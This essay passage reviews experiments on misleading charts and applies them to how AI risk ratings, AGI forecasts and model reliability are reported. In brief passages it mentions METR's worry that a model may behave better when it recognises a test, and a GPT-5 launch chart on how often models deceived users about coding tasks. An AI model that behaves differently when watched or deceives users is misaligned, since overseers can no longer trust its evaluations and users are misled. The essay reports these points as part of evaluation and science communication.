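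The charts looked more like those on social media and used invented data on subjects such as phone subscriptions and Netflix series. Some were bar charts with truncated axes, some were 3D pie charts, and others used icons scaled by height, so that an icon twice as tall covered four times the area. The correction was always an accurate version of the chart, in either the original colourful design or a plain one.

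Before the corrections, participants rated the differences in misleading charts 8.43 points higher than those in accurate ones. The bar and icon charts misled them, but the 3D pie charts did not. The corrections lowered ratings by 10.00 points, and the two designs did not differ significantly.

A drop of 10 points is larger than the whole exaggeration that the corrections were meant to remove. Ratings also fell for the pie charts, which had not misled people, so at least part of the drop probably has another cause. Wijnker and colleagues suggest that some charts, such as one about dating apps that break privacy law, may have provoked strong feelings that weakened by the second viewing. This study had no untreated group either.

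After the corrections, the gap between new misleading and new accurate charts was 6.01 points, 2.42 less than at the start. Wijnker and colleagues describe this drop as a small learning effect, but they estimated the two gaps in separate statistical models and report no test of the change. They report only that the remaining gap was significant. With 130 participants and a new set of subjects, a change of two points could easily be due to chance.

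The interviews give a better idea of what students learned. At first, many noticed that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. After the corrections, they spotted almost every truncated bar chart, called it misleading and were visibly pleased. They recognised the badly scaled icons less often and rarely thought the 3D pies were misleading. One student said that "you have to keep thinking, and keep looking at the numbers", and added that the graph still influences you a lot.

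### How large should a difference look?

The correction experiments treat people's ratings of a chart whose axis starts at zero as the correct ones. Strictly speaking, there is no right answer to whether a 15% difference in air pollution is "big". The students in the interviews often judged how big a difference was by whether the figures matched their own experience or whether they approved of them.

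Starting an axis at zero can also hide something important. Correll and colleagues cite a chart, tweeted by the American magazine *National Review*, that showed the average global temperature on an axis including zero degrees Fahrenheit, which made the warming since 1880 almost invisible. They argue that designers should decide how large a difference is meaningful for the subject and choose the axis accordingly, rather than divide charts into honest and dishonest ones.

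Questions with a right answer avoid this difficulty. Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, asked people to compare or estimate differences and percentage changes in bar charts of monthly profits. Truncation had little effect on how well they judged differences, and it impaired their judgement of percentage changes only when it reversed the order that the bars suggested.

Suppose one month's pair of bars shows profits rising from 80 to 100, a 25% increase, and another month's pair shows them rising from 60 to 72, a 20% increase. If the axis starts at 20, the visible parts of the bars grow by 33% and 30%, so the first increase still looks larger. If the axis starts at 50, the visible parts grow from 30 to 50 (67%) and from 10 to 22 (120%), so the second increase looks larger.

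These results seem to conflict with the nine-point effect that Driessen and colleagues measured. Their participants answered questions about a graph they had seen earlier and may have relied on their memory of a steep line, which could explain the difference. Despite its subtitle, "Less misleading than expected", the Bluebeak experiment contains the group's clearest evidence that truncation can cause errors and not just stronger impressions.

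### Does it help to know the trick?

Graph literacy seems to offer limited protection against misleading graphs. *Op deze vier manieren kun je misleidende grafieken succesvol debunken* ("Four ways to successfully debunk misleading graphs"; Wijnker, Willems and colleagues, 2022) reports that the bar charts misled people at every level of education and graph literacy. The effect was generally larger among people with less education or lower graph literacy. People with low graph literacy also responded more strongly to the corrections while they could see them. Among the vocational students and graduates, graph literacy made no significant difference to how much the charts misled them or how well the corrections worked.

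Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), an independent American team, found much the same in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*. Across their five studies, 83.5% of participants perceived larger differences when the axis was truncated. Graph literacy did not predict how strongly truncation affected someone. PhD students were susceptible too, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had received no warning. Truncation still misled people after the researchers had taught them about it.

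Correll and colleagues found that forgetting to look at the axis does not fully explain why truncated graphs mislead people. They asked 25 participants to type in the values of the first and last bars before judging the change. Participants generally read the values well, but truncation still made the change seem larger. In another experiment with 32 people, the researchers marked the truncation with a break in the bars or by fading the bars out at the bottom. Neither design significantly reduced the exaggeration, but the overall difference between the designs only just missed significance, so a larger study might find that such markings help a little.

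Corrections also have to reach people. In the group's experiments everyone saw the correction shortly after the misleading chart, which rarely happens outside a survey. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) describes warnings and fact-checks as difficult once a chart has spread, because false or misleading items tend to travel faster than corrections. Fixing a chart before publication is easier, and software such as Draco can already warn designers about risky choices. Wijnker and colleagues also urge news media to adopt clear rules for graphs. The News Checkers project started a column, *Grafiekpolitie* ("Graph police"), for misleading charts that are still published. The first instalment criticised an infographic in which Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways, used drawings of trees to exaggerate how much nature it was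 restoring.

Smeets's lectures are another way to prepare people. A lawyer had used one to make a misleading chart, but in the Scientific American interview Smeets defended continuing them, arguing that the other side would not have been fooled if they had known about such tricks.

The experiments support her decision more than her reason for it. People who know about truncated axes still tend to overestimate the difference, but they are more likely to notice a problem. An opponent who had attended the lecture might still have found the lawyer's chart impressive, but could have objected to it and shown the court an accurate version.

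## What do the findings imply for explaining AI risks, forecasts and reliability?

Smeets does not seem to have said anything prominent in public about how to explain AI. Neither the Dutch text of her February 2023 lecture, *Waarom feiten niet altijd overtuigen*, nor the news list on her Leiden University profile (as of May 2026) mentions the subject. Her website, *Ionica Smeets*, mentions AI in an account of a science gala she co-hosted in March 2022, where another speaker, Claes de Vreese, warned about deepfakes. One of her many newspaper columns may well discuss AI.

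Smeets has not applied her group's findings to AI herself, so doing so is an inference. Other researchers have studied some of these questions in experiments with AI systems, and those experiments are better evidence.

### When a company calls a risk "low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August it raised this to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report is 186 pages long, but most coverage led with that rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

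Anthropic gives a fuller conclusion in a separate report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, where it argues that the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes" is "very low but not negligible". Readers learn which harm the company means, but not how probable it is or over what period.

Readers can't infer a probability from how other fields use words like "unlikely" or "common", since "very unlikely" can mean up to 20% in an American intelligence report, while a side effect is called "common" from 1%. People also judge whether a probability is "low" by what they think is normal for that kind of event. A 1% chance of rain is low, but few people would board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. One reader may therefore take a "very low" risk of catastrophe to mean one in a million and another one in a hundred, without either misusing the words.

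A definition has to be in the sentence that journalists will copy. Few readers would see it elsewhere in the report, just as most participants in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues never opened the table behind a link.

The change from "very low" to "low" is just as hard to interpret, since the risk could have gone up by a tenth or become ten times as large. Anthropic might be able to estimate the size of the change even if it can't defend an absolute probability. "We think the risk has roughly doubled since February" would also be a judgement, but people could argue with it.

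Vague words also make agreement look stronger than it is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). It also criticised the reasoning in several places and worried that the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Two organisations can endorse the same phrase without noticing that the probabilities they have in mind differ by a factor of 100.

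METR was harsher about a different part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), on models that automate research and development. There too, Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was criticising the evidence, so the risk could still be very low. Climate scientists at the IPCC rate their confidence in a finding on a separate scale, and AI companies could do the same.

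The "low" rating is also narrower than a headline about "AI risk" suggests. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the August report treats misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons as separate threats. The rating that made the news covers only misalignment, and only for one company's models.

### "Experts expect AGI by 2050"

Forecasts usually come with numbers, but shortened versions of them can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do this on at least 90% of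 the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert (the middle one when all answers are ranked) gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.

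The 2050 figure thus leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 puts it back:

| AGI by | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This is approximate, because the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other. Still, saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" presents a roughly 40% chance as an expectation. The overall probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

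Reporting only the median makes 2050 look like a definite date, although the typical expert put half of the conditional probability outside the 26 years from 2039 to 2065. Someone choosing a career now may care more about the one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 than about the median. If a report gives only the range, a headline writer can choose either end and use the same survey to support "AGI by 2039" or "no AGI until 2065".

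The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how far experts disagree with each other, which would need a different set of figures. In the institute's earlier paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation. A reader who sees only one of them will think the experts know more than they do.

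The institute itself did some of the shortening. The heading above the AGI results reads "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and the condition appears only in the text below. According to another heading, experts predict that AI will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, but the median expert gave that a 50% chance. These headings are milder than the exaggerated health press releases, and the correct version is in the next paragraph, but a busy journalist will copy the heading.

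The institute had made a more serious mistake earlier. It asked experts what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic pointed out the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The two quantities are different, since someone who is sure that 23 out of 100 panelists will pick "rapid" must consider it almost impossible that most of them will. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*. The number itself was right, but putting a number beside a word does not help if the sentence misstates what the number measures.

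In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objected that another summary, the institute's blog post on when AI will forecast better than people, gave a very different account from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.

Economic forecasts are also easily reported without their conditions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Experts forecast growth of around 4% only if AI progress is rapid. Reporting that "experts forecast 4% growth" would leave out that condition.

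Averages can hide the most alarming part of a forecast. The same 2026 survey asked how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts who had answered twice averaged 8.06, close to the level for electricity. But across all experts, the average probability was 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, so they considered an impact above level 8 as likely as level 8 itself.

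The survey also covered questions other than probability. Over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 42% of the public. Smeets's lecture gives a reason to doubt that this gap means the public needs better information, because whether an impact is "positive" depends on what people value. About two thirds of each group expect AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

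### What does 50% success mean?

People often overlook the percentage in METR's measure of AI progress, the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They gave models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on the same kind of work. Models complete nearly all the short tasks and fail more often on long ones. The researchers fitted a curve of each model's success rate against task length, measured by how long people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time.

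The hours on the vertical axis of METR's graph are the time a person would need for a task, and the model may finish or fail in a fraction of that. Many people misread them as the time a model can work on its own. A model with a three-hour horizon fails on half of the tasks that would take a person three hours, and the tasks in the test are tidier than most office work.

Raising the required success rate to 80% cut the horizon to about a fifth of its length for the models in the 2025 paper. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Shortly before, when the record was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel to predict the highest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts, so the Mythos preview passed the public's forecast before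 the survey had closed.

Even 80% is less than most people would call reliable. If a job consists of five such tasks and each must succeed, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the success rate per task is 50%, the chance is about 3%. Both figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody checks the work between tasks. A fair description of the Mythos result would be that the model succeeds about four times in five on software tasks that take an expert three hours.

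### Bars that did not match their numbers

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in a livestream with several faulty bar charts, which The Verge described the same day. In a chart of coding scores, the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were equally tall, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. Another chart showed how often models deceived users about coding tasks. GPT-5's bar was labelled 50.0% but was shorter than the bar for an older model, o3, which was labelled 47.4%.

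OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup". It does look like carelessness, because the label in the second chart made GPT-5 seem worse than it was. OpenAI gave the correct figure, 16.5%, in its blog post.

These charts had a different fault from the truncated ones in the Leiden experiments, so the size of the effects found there is little guide to this case. The standard advice to look at the numbers works only for the first chart. In the second, the bar gave the right impression and the number was wrong, so viewers could notice only that the two did not match. OpenAI published accurate charts in the blog post, but livestream viewers had to look for them. In the Leiden experiments, a redrawn chart had an advantage only while people could see it.

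### How sure does a chatbot sound?

Most people judge a chatbot by its answers and never see a reliability chart. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge those answers. Participants read a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve the answers.

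The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. People then made more accurate estimates and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So words of doubt are useful to readers when they vary with the actual chance of error, unlike a disclaimer under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes.

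The exact wording used to express uncertainty also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

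Models also have to interpret such words when they summarise what people write. Belem and colleagues (2024) compared ten language models with human readers in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. Seven of the models assigned probabilities to the phrases much as people do. The task was to report how likely someone else thought a statement was, but prior knowledge of whether the statement was true influenced the models' answers more than people's.

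A chatbot that changes a report's "20%" to "unlikely" adds its own interpretation before the user makes theirs. Keeping the number would be safer. Whether the chatbot should also put numbers on its own answers depends on how well calibrated it is. If it says "90%" but is right only half the time, it gives people a more specific false impression than if it had said "probably". The models in these experiments are old by now, so the findings about readers will probably stay relevant longer than the findings about the models.

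### Rewriting a forecast

Take the claim that experts expect AGI by 2050. A version that follows the advice from the research on probability phrases could read:

> In spring 2026, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of experts forecast whether and when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance (likely, but far from certain) that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that this has happened. If they do, the middle estimate for the year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065.

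This wording puts the number before the word, which adds little. It leaves out the term "AGI" because readers would fill in their own definition, as passers-by in Manchester did with "river basin". The clause about the panel's agreement is clumsy, but it is what the experts forecast.

Nobody has tested this version on readers, and some will surely stop reading halfway. A headline could read "Experts see roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050", with the definition and range in the first paragraph. That figure comes from the multiplication above, not the survey, so the article should explain how the writer calculated it.

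### Is a number more than anyone knows?

Forecasts about a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked for calibration the way rain forecasts can. A probability of, say, 2% for an AI catastrophe may therefore suggest a precision that nobody has, and people will treat it as a measurement once it is in a headline. This is a good objection, and the history of the 23% shows how easily people give a number a meaning that isn't in its sources.

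The median year reported from a survey of AI timelines partly reflects choices made by the analysts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that analysts must first fit a continuous curve to each expert's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement calls.

The usual reply is to give a range and show how far experts disagree. AI Impacts recommends this, and criticises earlier graphs for showing a random selection of individual answers instead of the full range of opinion. A range such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" does not sound precise, but it gives readers more information than "low", which leaves them to guess the probability. In the Cambridge experiments, ranges did little to reduce trust, though none of those experiments were about forecasts.

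The reply has two weaknesses. First, readers in those experiments hardly reacted when the range became twice as wide, so a very wide range for AI risk may not strike readers as wide. Communicators would have to say in words that the experts disagree enormously. Second, experts can all be wrong in the same direction, and showing how much they disagree won't reveal that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI had progressed faster on a benchmark than most of the panel expected in the near term. Forecasts should therefore come with the forecasters' record on earlier questions, where they have one.

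On balance, giving a range is better than using a word when the people making the claim already have a range in mind, because the word only hides it. If they would have to make one up for the press release, they can instead describe what they tested, what they could not test and what would change their minds. But a company that rates a risk "very low" and releases a model on that basis has already judged the probability to be below some level, and it can tell the public what that level is.
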